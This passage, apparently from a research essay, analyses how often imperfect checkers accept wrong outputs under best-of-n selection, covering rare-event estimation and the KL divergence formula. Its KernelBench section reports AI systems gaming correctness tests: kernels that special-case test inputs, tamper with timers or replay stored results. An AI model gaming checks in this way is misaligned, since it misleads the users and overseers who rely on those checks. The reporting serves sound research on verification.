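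Angell and colleagues compared 1,000 importance samples with 10,000 plain samples per request, using 313 harmful requests and five models. The estimates mostly agreed, and across their tests the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. However, they left out requests for which the plain samples contained no harmful answer. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the method's accuracy for probabilities well below 0.0001, although some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10^-12. The method also needs the model's weights, and it treats a judge model's verdicts as correct even though the judge can be wrong.

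If an altered model almost never produces some kind of false accept, the estimate will usually miss that kind, and the sample won't show that it is missing. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) reduce this risk by combining samples from several distributions with different amounts of bias. To sample from each distribution, they cut a completion at some point, let the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the change by a rule that favours unusual scores. They don't need the model's weights for this.

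Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, by estimating how often it writes text that is hard to read. Using about 400 million generated tokens for each method, they estimated probabilities orders of magnitude below those that direct sampling could detect. Some of the tail estimates still changed by nearly 100% when they doubled the number of steps, so these estimates are probably right only to an order of magnitude.

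### Splitting a rare event into stages

Splitting replaces one rare event with a chain of more likely ones. The tester picks a score that rises towards the event and sets a series of thresholds on it. The probability of reaching the last threshold is the probability of reaching the first, times the probability of reaching the second given the first, and so on. Six stages with a probability of 0.1 each give an overall probability of 10^-6.

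At each stage, the program discards samples below the threshold, copies those above it, and varies the copies to produce new samples. With 1,000 independent samples at each of six stages, the standard error would be about 23%. Plain sampling would need more than 18 million draws to match that. In practice, the copies remain partly alike, so the error is larger.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested splitting on probabilities from 10^-9 to 10^-5. They estimated how often a particular token was the model's most likely next token after a random input, and their score was that token's margin over the most likely other token. Their models had one, two and four layers, small enough to run on more than four billion random inputs to get reference values for the probabilities. They sampled activations from a distribution fitted to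 the model's own instead of searching over texts.

Importance sampling over texts often returned zero for the rarest tokens in these tests. Splitting mostly avoided these zeros, and its estimates were centred closer to the reference values than those of an older activation-based method, which tended to overestimate. But errors for individual tokens were large, with a spread of between 0.6 and 3.1 orders of magnitude across the tested methods. Some sampled activations may also correspond to no possible text. Parulekar and Liu present their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certified bounds.

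*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies splitting to models whose internals are hidden, by building sets of prompts and responses of increasing severity. This method doesn't need activations, but it still requires a graded score.

### Weighted ensembles

A weighted ensemble also favours promising samples, but does so while the model is still writing. Every token comes from the original model. The procedure starts with, say, 100 empty answers that each have a weight of 0.01, then repeats three steps:

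1. Extend each partial answer by some number of tokens.
2. Group the partial answers into bins by a signal of progress towards the event.
3. Copy or drop answers at random until the bins have equal numbers, and share each bin's total weight equally among its members.

If two of the 100 answers look promising, the third step turns them into 50 copies with a weight of 0.0004 each. The other 98 become 50 answers with a weight of 0.0196 each. At the end, the estimate is the total weight of the answers that count as the event. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) proves that the estimate is correct on average for any choice of bins, so poor bins only make it more variable.

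One test of this method used toxic stories from a 33-million-parameter model. For one prompt, the probability of a toxic story was 1.24 × 10^-5, estimated from about a million plain samples. The best versions of the method grouped early drafts by the model's internal activations and later ones by a toxicity score. With 14,336 samples per run, their estimates, averaged over 40 runs, were within 1% to 4% of the plain-sampling estimate.

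That agreement is partly luck. The reference value comes from only about 13 toxic stories, so its standard error is 28%. Estimates from single runs of the best versions had a standard deviation of about 2 × 10^-5, which is larger than the probability itself, and these versions were only about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Using the toxicity score throughout was worse than plain sampling, and random bins gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs. Liu and colleagues also tried the steered-model method of Angell and colleagues on this prompt, and its estimates varied more between runs than plain sampling's would, although the method may not suit the small model.

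Weighted ensembles also let someone testing a checker reuse the samples after changing the definition of the event. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold so that more stories counted, their activation-based versions stayed within about 3% of the reference values. Two methods targeted at the original event underestimated the new event's probability by about 60% at the lowest threshold. A tester who later obtains a better ground truth could likewise relabel the old outputs.

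### Extrapolating across prompts

Even a good estimate of p for each tested prompt doesn't cover the prompts that users will send later. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the largest p among many future prompts from the largest values in a smaller test. They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Extreme value theory suggests that the top of this plot is roughly straight, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

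Suppose one prompt in 100 has p above 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has p above 0.001. Between these points, −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in rarity, one prompt in 10,000 has p above 0.0056 and one in 100,000 has p above 0.02.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, and 72% were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, versus 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. In most of these tests, p was the probability of one specified sentence, which the researchers could calculate directly from token probabilities.

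A smaller test estimated p by sampling 100 to 500 outputs per prompt, and the average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. This test covered 10,000 prompts in all, involved much larger probabilities, and needed prompts on which the behaviour had already appeared.

The method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. Angell and colleagues had a model rewrite 309 requests in 25 ways each, and some of these small changes in wording changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Their estimates on 30% of the rewrites still predicted the worst case among the other 70% well.

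### Whether false accepts supply what these methods need

None of these rare-event studies applied its method to a checker's false accepts. The requirements are harder to meet for false accepts than for harmful answers or unusual tokens.

| Method | Requirement | Availability for false accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | An altered model that produces the event often, or a smooth score to bias towards | Limited: a tester who has seen no false accepts has few examples to steer by |
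| Splitting | A score that rises in stages towards the event | Partial: many checkers give a score for acceptance, but not for being wrong and accepted |
| Weighted ensemble | A signal of progress from unfinished answers | Uncertain: unit tests usually cannot run on half a program, though activations might help |
| Tail extrapolation | Several prompts with a measurable p, and a tail that follows a steady trend | Missing after a clean audit, unless the tester can calculate p from token probabilities |

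A pass/fail result doesn't show how close an output came to being a false accept. Dorman and colleagues say that a property that is zero for nearly every output needs a smoothly varying substitute that correlates well with it. For code, one candidate is the share of tests passed. It could help on a hard problem where the checker accepts one draw in 100,000 and half of the accepted programs are wrong, since false accepts are rare there mainly because few programs are accepted at all. On an easy problem where the checker accepts 20% of draws and one accepted program in 100,000 is wrong, the same score would mostly lead to correct programs, so the tester would need a second signal, such as how many tests in an extended suite an accepted program fails.

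These methods would also be convenient to test on code, because a program could label a million samples automatically using HumanEval's basic and extended tests. At p = 0.0001, about 100 of those samples would be false accepts, enough to measure p to within about 10% and compare it with an estimate from a few thousand samples.

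## How often does best-of-n return a false accept it has drawn?

At p = 0.001, a thousand draws include at least one false accept 63% of the time. But best-of-n returns only the output the checker scores highest, so how often it returns a false accept it has drawn depends on how the checker scores false accepts relative to the other outputs.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact probabilities by arranging every output the base model can produce along a line from 0 to 1. The outputs run from lowest score to highest, and each takes up a length equal to its probability. Drawing one output is then the same as picking a random point on the line, and best-of-n returns the output at the rightmost of n random points. The rightmost point lands to the left of a position t exactly when all n points do, which has probability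 t^n.

Now take any band of scores. Let F be the probability that one draw scores at or below the top of the band, and G the probability that it scores below the bottom. The winner scores at or below the top with probability F^n and below the bottom with probability G^n, so best-of-n returns an output from the band with probability

F^n − G^n

Beirami and colleagues assume that no two outputs have the same score. If some do, the formula still holds for the tied outputs as a group, and random tie-breaking splits the group's chance in proportion to the base model's probabilities, because the draws that land in the group are independent samples from the base model restricted to that group. Picking one of those draws at random doesn't change their distribution.

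Best-of-n multiplies the probability of returning an output from a narrow band at position t by about n·t^(n−1). With ten draws, an output at the top becomes ten times as likely as in a single draw, while one in the middle becomes about 50 times less likely. Only outputs in the top 23% become more likely with ten draws, and only those in the top 0.7% with 1,000.

### Three rankings of the same outputs

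In the running example, the outputs that the checker rejects occupy the line from 0 to 0.799. The correct outputs it accepts (20% of all outputs) and the false accepts (0.1%) lie above 0.799, in an order that depends on the checker.

Suppose first that false accepts outscore every correct answer. They occupy the stretch from 0.999 to 1, so F = 1 and G = 1 − p. Best-of-n then returns a false accept with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is the chance of drawing at least one.

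If correct answers always outscore false accepts, the false accepts occupy the score quantiles from 0.799 to 0.8, and the probability of returning one is 0.8^n − 0.799^n. This probability is 0.1% for one draw, peaks at 0.204% for four or five draws, and drops to 0.03% by 20 draws. It rises at first because a small pool often contains no correct answer (41% of the time with four draws), so a false accept only has to outscore rejected outputs. As n grows, the pool almost always contains a correct answer, which outscores any false accept. When p is small, the peak comes at roughly one over the probability of a correct, accepted answer.

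With a pass/fail checker, all accepted outputs tie. Best-of-n returns an accepted output with probability 1 − (1 − a)^n, and a share p/a of accepted outputs is wrong, so it returns a false accept with probability

(p/a)(1 − (1 − a)^n)

This rate levels off at the false share, about 0.5%, which is also the rate for resampling until acceptance. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar result for graded checkers. Under mild conditions, as the number of draws grows, best-of-n and resampling with an ever stricter threshold approach the same accuracy.

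The table shows how often best-of-n returns a false accept on this prompt.

| Draws, n | False accepts score highest | Correct answers score highest | Pass/fail checker, random ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 4 | 0.40% | 0.20% | 0.29% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.13% | 0.44% |
| 100 | 9.5% | practically 0% | 0.50% |
| 1,000 | 63% | practically 0% | 0.50% |

The first of the three ranking columns also gives the chance that the pool contains a false accept. Dividing another column by it gives the chance that best-of-n returns a false accept it has drawn. For the pass/fail checker, that chance falls from about 45% with ten draws to 0.8% with a thousand, because a pool of a thousand also contains about 200 correct answers that tie with the false accept.

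The three columns differ widely at a thousand draws, but at four draws they are so close that a tester would need on the order of 10,000 labelled runs to tell them apart. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that, without further assumptions about the scores, an imperfect checker's accuracy at small n, however precisely a tester measures it, is compatible with an eventual accuracy of either zero or 100%.

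Many graded checkers will fall between these cases. Suppose that one in ten false accepts outscores every correct answer and the other nine score below every correct answer. Best-of-n then returns a false accept 9.5% of the time at 1,000 draws and 63% of the time at 10,000. Although the checker ranks most false accepts properly, best-of-n needs only ten times as many draws to return one as often as it would if all of them outscored every correct answer. At large n, the result depends on which outputs have the very highest scores, even if they are a tiny share of the total.

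### When correct answers are rarer than false accepts

The pass/fail checker looks safe in the table because correct answers outnumber false accepts by 200 to 1. On a harder prompt, p might still be 0.001 while only 0.01% of draws are correct and accepted. The acceptance rate is then 0.0011, and the false share is 0.001/0.0011, or 91%. An accepted output that best-of-n returns is therefore wrong 91% of the time for any n. Raising n only increases the chance that at least one draw is accepted.

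| Draws, n | False accepts score highest | Correct answers score highest | Pass/fail checker, random ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 57% | 61% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 37% | 91% |
| 100,000 | practically 100% | 0.005% | 91% |

Even if the checker always ranks correct answers above false accepts, best-of-n can return a false accept when the pool contains no correct answer. With 1,000 draws, 90% of pools contain none, and best-of-n returns a false accept 57% of the time. The rate peaks at about 72% near 2,400 draws and doesn't fall below 1% until about 46,000.

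Across prompts, a late first acceptance is some evidence that the accepted answer is wrong. The first acceptance takes an average of five draws on the easy prompt and about 900 on the hard one. An easy prompt goes 50 draws without an acceptance only about once in 75,000 tries. If a system receives equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, an answer first accepted after the fiftieth draw almost certainly belongs to a hard prompt, and is wrong about 91% of the time. For any single prompt, however, the number of draws before the first acceptance is unrelated to whether the accepted answer is correct.

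### Two limits on amplification

Best-of-n can return a false accept only if it draws one. If a single draw is a false accept with probability p, then n draws include at least one with probability at most np, so selection can multiply the probability of a false accept by at most n. This bound doesn't depend on the checker, so it covers every rule that picks one of n independent draws, including one designed to favour wrong answers. When false accepts score highest, best-of-n comes close to this limit as long as np is small. For example, ten draws raise the probability from 0.1% to 0.996%, a factor of 9.96.

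A pass/fail checker has a second limit, 1/a, which doesn't depend on n. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of each accepted output by (1 − (1 − a)^n)/a, and this factor is the sum of a geometric series:

1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + … + (1 − a)^(n−1)

Each of the n terms is at most 1, so the sum is at most n. The infinite series adds up to 1/a, so the sum is also below 1/a. For rejected outputs, the factor is (1 − a)^(n−1), which is at most 1.

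Suppose a program draws outputs one at a time and stops at the first acceptance or after n draws. It always makes the first draw, makes the second with probability 1 − a, the third with probability (1 − a)², and so on. The series therefore sums to the average number of draws, and the chance of returning a false accept is p times that average. Without the cap of n draws, the program resamples until acceptance, and the average is exactly 1/a.

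On the easy prompt, 1/a is about 5, so no number of draws can raise the rate of false accepts from 0.1% to more than 0.5%. On the hard prompt, 1/a is 909, so this limit offers almost no protection.

The 1/a limit applies to each prompt separately, so applying it to an average acceptance rate can badly understate the risk. If half of the prompts are easy and half are hard, the pass/fail checker with 1,000 draws returns a false accept on 0.5% of the easy prompts and 61% of the hard ones, or about 31% overall. That is about 300 times the single-draw rate, whereas a limit based on the average acceptance rate of about 10% would be tenfold. The factor-n limit also holds for the average, because n is the same for every prompt.

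### Gating, then ranking

Many systems filter outputs with a pass/fail test and then rank those that pass. Anthropic's high-compute setup, described earlier, works this way. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) evaluates a similar design that removes programs that fail the first few tests and ranks the rest with a reward model.

Ranking the accepted answers by a second score replaces the random tie-break, so the 1/a limit no longer has to hold. If the second score favours correct answers, false accepts soon become rare on the easy prompt. If it is unrelated to correctness, ranking is equivalent to picking an accepted answer at random, and the rate stays near 0.5%. But if false accepts rank highest, best-of-n again returns one whenever it has drawn one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1,000 draws that is 63% instead of 0.5%, with the same base model and the same test.

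There is a general reason to expect wrong outputs to win when the second score measures speed or cost. The test is meant to ensure that an output does the required work, and an output that passes without doing that work saves the time it would have taken.

GPU kernels, small programs that run a calculation on a graphics processor, are a clear example. In KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 problems, language models try to replace operations from the machine-learning library PyTorch with faster kernels. A test checks each kernel's output against PyTorch's on random inputs, and the kernels that pass are compared on speed.

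*KernelBench v0.1*, a post by Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab about an update to the benchmark, calculates how fast a correct kernel can run. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. An H100 processor can do at most about 990 trillion per second at the relevant precision, so a correct kernel needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. A kernel that skips the multiplication can run faster. The post describes kernels that compute nothing and still pass because the test reads their output from memory that already holds the reference answer. It recommends carefully inspecting any output with a high score.

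In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) document a case that closely matches the arithmetic. They drew five kernels per problem from each of seven models and kept the fastest one that passed, which is best-of-five with a gate and a ranking. One problem was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The test input was an array of 1.6 billion numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output was identical to the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the array had the dimensions used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. This kernel passed and ran 374 times as fast as PyTorch, the highest speedup in the benchmark.

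A correct kernel has to read and write all 1.6 billion numbers, so it could hardly have beaten this one. If ties had been broken at random, a correct kernel in the same pool would have had an equal chance of being selected. Zhang and colleagues caught the shortcut by testing on negated inputs. Tests that varied only the array's size would have missed it, because the kernel actually computed ReLU for any other dimensions.

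They consider the ReLU shortcut a deliberate exploit, but an ordinary mistake can be selected in the same way. For another problem, GPT-5.5 had to calculate a variance as one step of a longer operation. It used the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which takes only one pass through the data but loses accuracy when the two numbers are large and nearly equal. On the standard inputs the error was below 0.0001, and the kernel passed. With the inputs tripled, the largest error was 0.236. One stable method calculates the mean first and then makes a second pass through the data, which takes longer. A selection rule that rewards speed will therefore tend to pick the unstable formula when the test doesn't expose its error.

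On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one of the seven models had a kernel that passed the standard test but failed the stricter one. Adding the stricter test lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup on the simplest problems from 1.37 to 1.17, as one would expect if the false accepts were unusually fast.

A few wrong kernels passed the stricter test too. Two judge models reviewed 453 kernels that had passed it and run faster than PyTorch, and both flagged the same six. Zhang and colleagues inspected these and confirmed four as exploits, 0.9% of the 453. One combined the wrong pairs of numbers but then averaged over a billion random results, so its answer was almost right. The 0.9% excludes eight kernels that only one judge flagged, although Zhang and colleagues describe those as incorrect simplifications with errors within the tolerance. Counting them as false accepts would raise the share to 2.6%.

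High speed alone doesn't prove that a kernel is wrong. On three problems the correct answer is always zero, and GPT-5.5 detected this and wrote kernels that returned zeros, with speedups of up to 235 times. Those kernels were correct, but Zhang and colleagues dropped the three problems because they didn't measure skill at writing kernels.

For the same reason, some widely reported "fake" speedups are weak evidence about false accepts. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, found that their system's average speedup on KernelBench fell from 3.13x to 1.49x when they excluded flawed problems. But they had flagged most of those problems only because the PyTorch version was inefficient, and a correct kernel can be much faster than an inefficient baseline. One of their two examples of cheating, a kernel with a 51x speedup,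 just avoids a wasteful matrix multiplication.

Sakana AI, the company behind that work, had an earlier system with a clearer failure. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company acknowledged the system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The system improved its kernels over many rounds instead of drawing them independently, so the formula for n independent draws doesn't apply to it directly.

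The second score can be wrong as well. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), some early runs reported speedups of more than 1,000 times, in a setting where a kernel could return a stored result after the first iteration and still pass. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 kernel submissions from AI agents, or 14.5% of the total, for exploits. The most common exploit, found in 259 submissions, was calculating at a lower precision than the task required. Another 134 submissions tampered with functions such as the timer, and 67 stored the correct result during the correctness check and replayed it during the timing run. A kernel that replays a stored result gives the right numbers in the test, but it is still a false accept for a user who wants a faster calculation.

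### How common such outputs are

Some rough measurements of p in the law 1 − (1 − p)^n exist for GPU kernels. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that KernelBench's original test passed 2,472 of 2,638 kernels, and that a stricter checker rejected 1,487 of those. If the stricter checker is right, 60% of the passing kernels were false accepts. Reducing the test's numerical tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 only lowered that share to about 57%.

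With a false share of 60%, a random choice among accepted kernels is wrong more often than not. If wrong kernels were always faster and every problem had the same false share, the fastest of five accepted kernels would be wrong 99% of the time. However, the 2,638 kernels had all been accepted already, so the figures don't give p for a single draw from a model.

*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, reports the rate of hacks among all submissions to three live competitions open to both people and coding agents. Of 141,800 submissions, 4,889 (3.45%) were hacks. The rate fell to 0.37% after the organisers added a system of rules, physical speed limits and a judge model.

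If each submission were an independent draw and hacks always ranked first, the best of 20 submissions would be a hack about half the time at the original rate, and the best of 100 would be a hack 97% of the time. At the lower rate, the best of 100 would be a hack 31% of the time. Real submissions are not independent, since contestants revise their work and can submit the same exploit repeatedly. If hacks cluster among a few contestants, a typical contestant's 100 submissions are less likely to include a hack than 100 independent draws would be.

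## Where does the formula log n − (n−1)/n for the KL divergence come from?

Best-of-n makes some outputs more common and others rarer, and the KL divergence combines these changes into one number. Papers usually calculate it as log n − (n−1)/n, which is 1.40 nats for ten samples. The formula doesn't depend on the prompt, the model or the checker, because its derivation uses only the ranked line from 0 to 1 and the rightmost of n random points on it.

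### The derivation

Suppose that no two outputs have the same score, and that each output is so improbable that it takes up almost no length on the line. Each output is then a single point u, which is its rank, and the rank of a single draw is uniform between 0 and 1.

1. As before, the best of n draws ranks at or below u with probability u^n.
2. The derivative of u^n is n·u^(n−1), the density of the winner's rank. A single draw has density 1 everywhere, so n·u^(n−1) is also the ratio of new to old probability at rank u.
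3. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over returned outputs, which is log n + (n−1) × (average of log u).
4. Under the winner's density, the average of log u is ∫ n·u^(n−1) log u du from 0 to 1. The function u^n log u − u^n/n has the right derivative. It equals −1/n at u = 1 and tends to zero at u = 0, so the average is −1/n.
5. Substituting this into step 3 gives

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

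For n = 1 the formula gives zero, as it should. It is only an upper bound for real outputs, because each has nonzero probability and they may tie.

The derivation discards the scores' values at the start, because only their order affects which answer is selected. A checker that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one gives the same KL divergence as a checker with exactly the opposite ranking.

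Statisticians call the replacement of values by ranks the probability integral transformation. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Zahedi had already used it in *Information properties of order statistics and spacings* (2004) to study the KL divergence between order statistics (a sample's values sorted by size) and the distribution that produced them. The winning score in best-of-n is the largest order statistic.

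### Why the answer is close to log n

Keeping only outputs from a set of probability s gives a KL divergence of log(1/s), so a rule that returned only outputs from the top 1/n of the ranking would have a divergence of exactly log n. Best-of-n is less strict, since with 100 draws the winner comes from the top 1% only about 63% of the time.

The KL divergence is less than log n because the ratio n·u^(n−1) reaches n only at the very top. For best-of-100, the ratio is 100 there but only about 50 for the median winner, and it is about 5 or less for one winner in twenty. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio over winners gives 3.62 nats, compared with 4.61 for log 100.

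The difference, (n−1)/n, is always less than 1 nat. Since 1 nat corresponds to a factor of e, or about 2.7, best-of-n with a large n has about the same KL divergence as a rule that keeps the top 2.7/n of the ranking. The last column of the table gives the exact share.

| Samples, n | Keeping the top 1/n: log n | Best-of-n: log n − (n−1)/n | Top share with the same KL divergence as best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
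| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 82% |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 53% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.40 | 25% |
| 100 | 4.61 | 3.62 | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | 0.27% |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 8.21 | 0.027% |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.00 | 0.0045% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 12.82 | 0.00027% |

Beyond the first few samples, each tenfold rise in n adds only about 2.3 nats, the natural logarithm of 10, to the KL divergence. Going from 100 samples to 1,000 takes 900 more draws and adds 2.29 nats. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 takes 9,000 more draws and adds 2.30 nats. Doubling the number of samples adds about 0.7 nats, whether from 100 or from 100,000.

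### What researchers used it for

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues stated the formula without a derivation in a footnote to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using reinforcement learning against a reward model. They also tried best-of-n with the same kind of reward model, as a simple alternative that needs no training, and wanted to know how far each method moved from the starting model.

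One can estimate a trained model's KL divergence from the starting model by comparing the two models' probabilities on sampled outputs. Best-of-n has no separate model to supply these probabilities, so a formula that needs only n is convenient. Stiennon and colleagues listed best-of-8 at 1.2 nats and best-of-512 at 5.2, while their two final reinforcement-learning models were at 14 and 18 nats. Taken at face value, the formula implies that best-of-n would need about 3.3 million samples per post to reach 14 nats and about 180 million to reach 18. When the two methods achieved the same average reward, people judged their summaries to be of similar quality, although reinforcement learning had moved further from the starting model.

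A plot of quality against KL divergence also needs the quality at each n. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, a system that answers questions by browsing the web, worked out an efficient way to estimate it. The obvious method is to run best-of-n many times and average the results, but every run uses up n samples. They instead drew N samples once, with N at least as large as n, sorted them by the reward model's score, and considered every possible subset of n. The sample ranked i-th from the bottom wins a subset only if the other n − 1 members come from the i − 1 samples below it. It therefore wins a fraction

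C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)

of all subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. These fractions serve as weights in an average of the samples' quality. With four samples and n = 2 there are six pairs. The top sample wins three of them, the second two, the third one and the last none.

The same N samples give an estimate for every n up to N. Someone testing a checker can assign each false accept a quality of 1 and every other sample 0. The weighted average then estimates how often best-of-n returns a false accept, provided the program orders tied samples randomly. The estimate is least reliable when n is close to N, because it then depends on a few top-ranked samples, and on only one when n = N.

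Nakano and colleagues measured quality with a second reward model, trained on separate data. They found that its predictions matched human preferences well for n up to 64, but expected it to overestimate quality at larger n, as selection began to exploit its errors as well.

In April 2022, Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao combined the two calculations in a post for OpenAI and applied them to *WebGPT*. They included the condition that no single score has a positive probability. They also wrote that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to get that far, so they considered it suitable only for small amounts of optimization.

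Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the formula the horizontal axis of their experiments. A large "gold" reward model took the place of human judges, and smaller reward models learned to imitate it. For best-of-n against a smaller model, they described the change in the gold score with the curve

d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. They chose this shape using runs of up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on a run of up to 60,000. The sixtyfold increase in n moved d only from 2.4 to 3.2.

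For best-of-n alone, plotting quality against KL divergence is the same as plotting it against the number of samples on a compressed scale, because the formula depends only on n. KL divergence is useful for putting best-of-n and another method on one graph, but Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare how much two methods have optimized. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization. They point out that a model can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the KL divergence without affecting either score.

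### A second proof

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, derives the same expression with a proof that also covers tied scores. The proof relies on the data processing inequality, which says that applying the same processing to two sources of data cannot make them easier to tell apart, and so cannot raise the KL divergence between them. The processing can round the data, merge categories or add noise.

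For example, the ranks of best-of-2 outputs have a KL divergence of 0.193 nats from those of single draws. If an observer records only whether each output came from the top or bottom half of the ranking, the KL divergence is smaller. Single draws come from the top half 50% of the time and best-of-2 outputs 75% of the time, which gives 0.75 log 1.5 + 0.25 log 0.5, or 0.131 nats. The difference is lost because the observer ignores the order within each half.

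Mroueh starts from n independent random numbers with an exponential distribution of mean 1, which one can think of as waiting times. The proof then turns waiting times into outputs:

1. The longest of n waiting times is at most x with probability (1 − e^(−x))^n. Substituting u = 1 − e^(−x) leads to the same integral as before, so the KL divergence of the longest time from a single time is exactly log n − (n−1)/n.
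2. Each waiting time becomes a score by matching percentiles: the median time becomes the checker's median score, and so on. A longer time never gets a lower score, so the longest time becomes the highest score. A single time now has the distribution of one draw's score, and the longest time has that of the best-of-n score.
3. Each score becomes an output by a random choice among the base model's outputs with that score, in proportion to their probabilities. A single draw's score gives back the base model's distribution. The highest of n scores gives the distribution of best-of-n, because best-of-n breaks ties at random.

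Steps 2 and 3 process the longest time and the single time in the same way, so by the data processing inequality, the KL divergence between the resulting outputs is at most log n − (n−1)/n. The divergence equals this bound when the exact waiting time can be recovered from the output. A pass/fail checker makes this impossible, because step 2 turns every time above some cutoff into the same verdict.

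Beirami and colleagues had proved the upper bound earlier, by a direct calculation that assumed finitely many outputs and no tied scores. Mroueh's proof needs neither assumption, but it requires that a single random rule can perform step 3 for both distributions, which random tie-breaking guarantees.

Mroueh also shows why the square root of the KL divergence is a natural scale for the checker's score. If the base model's scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, selection can raise the average score by at most σ√(2·KL). For best-of-100 this limit is 2.69σ, which is fairly tight, since the maximum of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.51σ above the mean. The limit applies to the checker's score, which may rise while correctness falls.

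### Bounds for other divergences

The data processing inequality holds for many measures of difference besides KL divergence, including a large family called f-divergences, so the same proof bounds them too. An f-divergence applies a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to the ratio of new to old probability and averages the result over the base model's outputs. For best-of-n, the upper bound is the integral of f(n·u^(n−1)) over u from 0 to 1. The table gives the results Mroueh derives, with values for n = 100. "Ratio" means new probability divided by old.

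| Divergence | What it measures | Upper bound | At n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | average log ratio over returned outputs | log n − (n−1)/n | 3.62 nats |
| Rényi, order 2 | logarithm of the average ratio over returned outputs | log(n²/(2n−1)) | 3.92 nats |
| Chi-squared | average ratio over returned outputs, minus 1 | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 49.25 |
| Total variation | largest change in the probability of any set of outputs | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.945 |
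| Squared Hellinger | total squared difference between the square roots of the probabilities | 2(√n − 1)²/(n+1) | 1.60, out of at most 2 |
| KL in the other direction | divergence of the base model from best-of-n | n − 1 − log n | 94.4 nats |

The Rényi divergence of order α is at most log(n^α/(α(n−1)+1))/(α−1). Higher orders give more weight to the outputs whose probability rises most. As α approaches 1, the bound becomes the KL formula. As α goes to infinity, the bound approaches log n, where n is the largest factor by which best-of-n can multiply any output's probability.

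The total variation bound is reached on the ranks where the ratio is above 1. At n = 100, these are the ranks above about 0.955. A single draw lands there 4.5% of the time and the best of 100 lands there 99.0% of the time, a difference of 94.5 percentage points. At n = 2, the largest possible difference is 25 points.

The last row averages over the base model's outputs instead of the returned ones. Half of the base model's outputs come from the bottom half of the ranking, which best-of-100 almost never returns, and that half contributes most of the 94.4 nats.

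Raising n from 100 to 1,000 increases the chi-squared bound about tenfold, from 49 to 499, but raises the KL formula's value only from 3.62 to 5.91 nats. This is because the chi-squared bound averages the ratios themselves, while the KL formula averages their logarithms.

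## When is the true KL divergence smaller than the formula?

Suppose a model has only two outputs, heads and tails, each with probability 1/2, and the checker gives heads the higher score. Best-of-n returns tails only if all n draws are tails, which has probability 2^(−n). With ten draws, it returns heads 99.9% of the time. The KL divergence from the base model is then 0.685 nats, while the formula gives 1.40. With a thousand draws, the true value is 0.693, or log 2, while the formula gives 5.91. The formula grows without limit as n increases, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2 because selection can at most double the probability of heads.

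Beirami and colleagues use this example to refute the then-common claim that log n − (n−1)/n is the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. They show that the formula is an upper bound for every prompt, and so also for the average over prompts. Papers that used the formula to compare best-of-n with other methods may have overstated how far best-of-n moves from the base model, but cannot have understated it.

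### Where the formula overcounts

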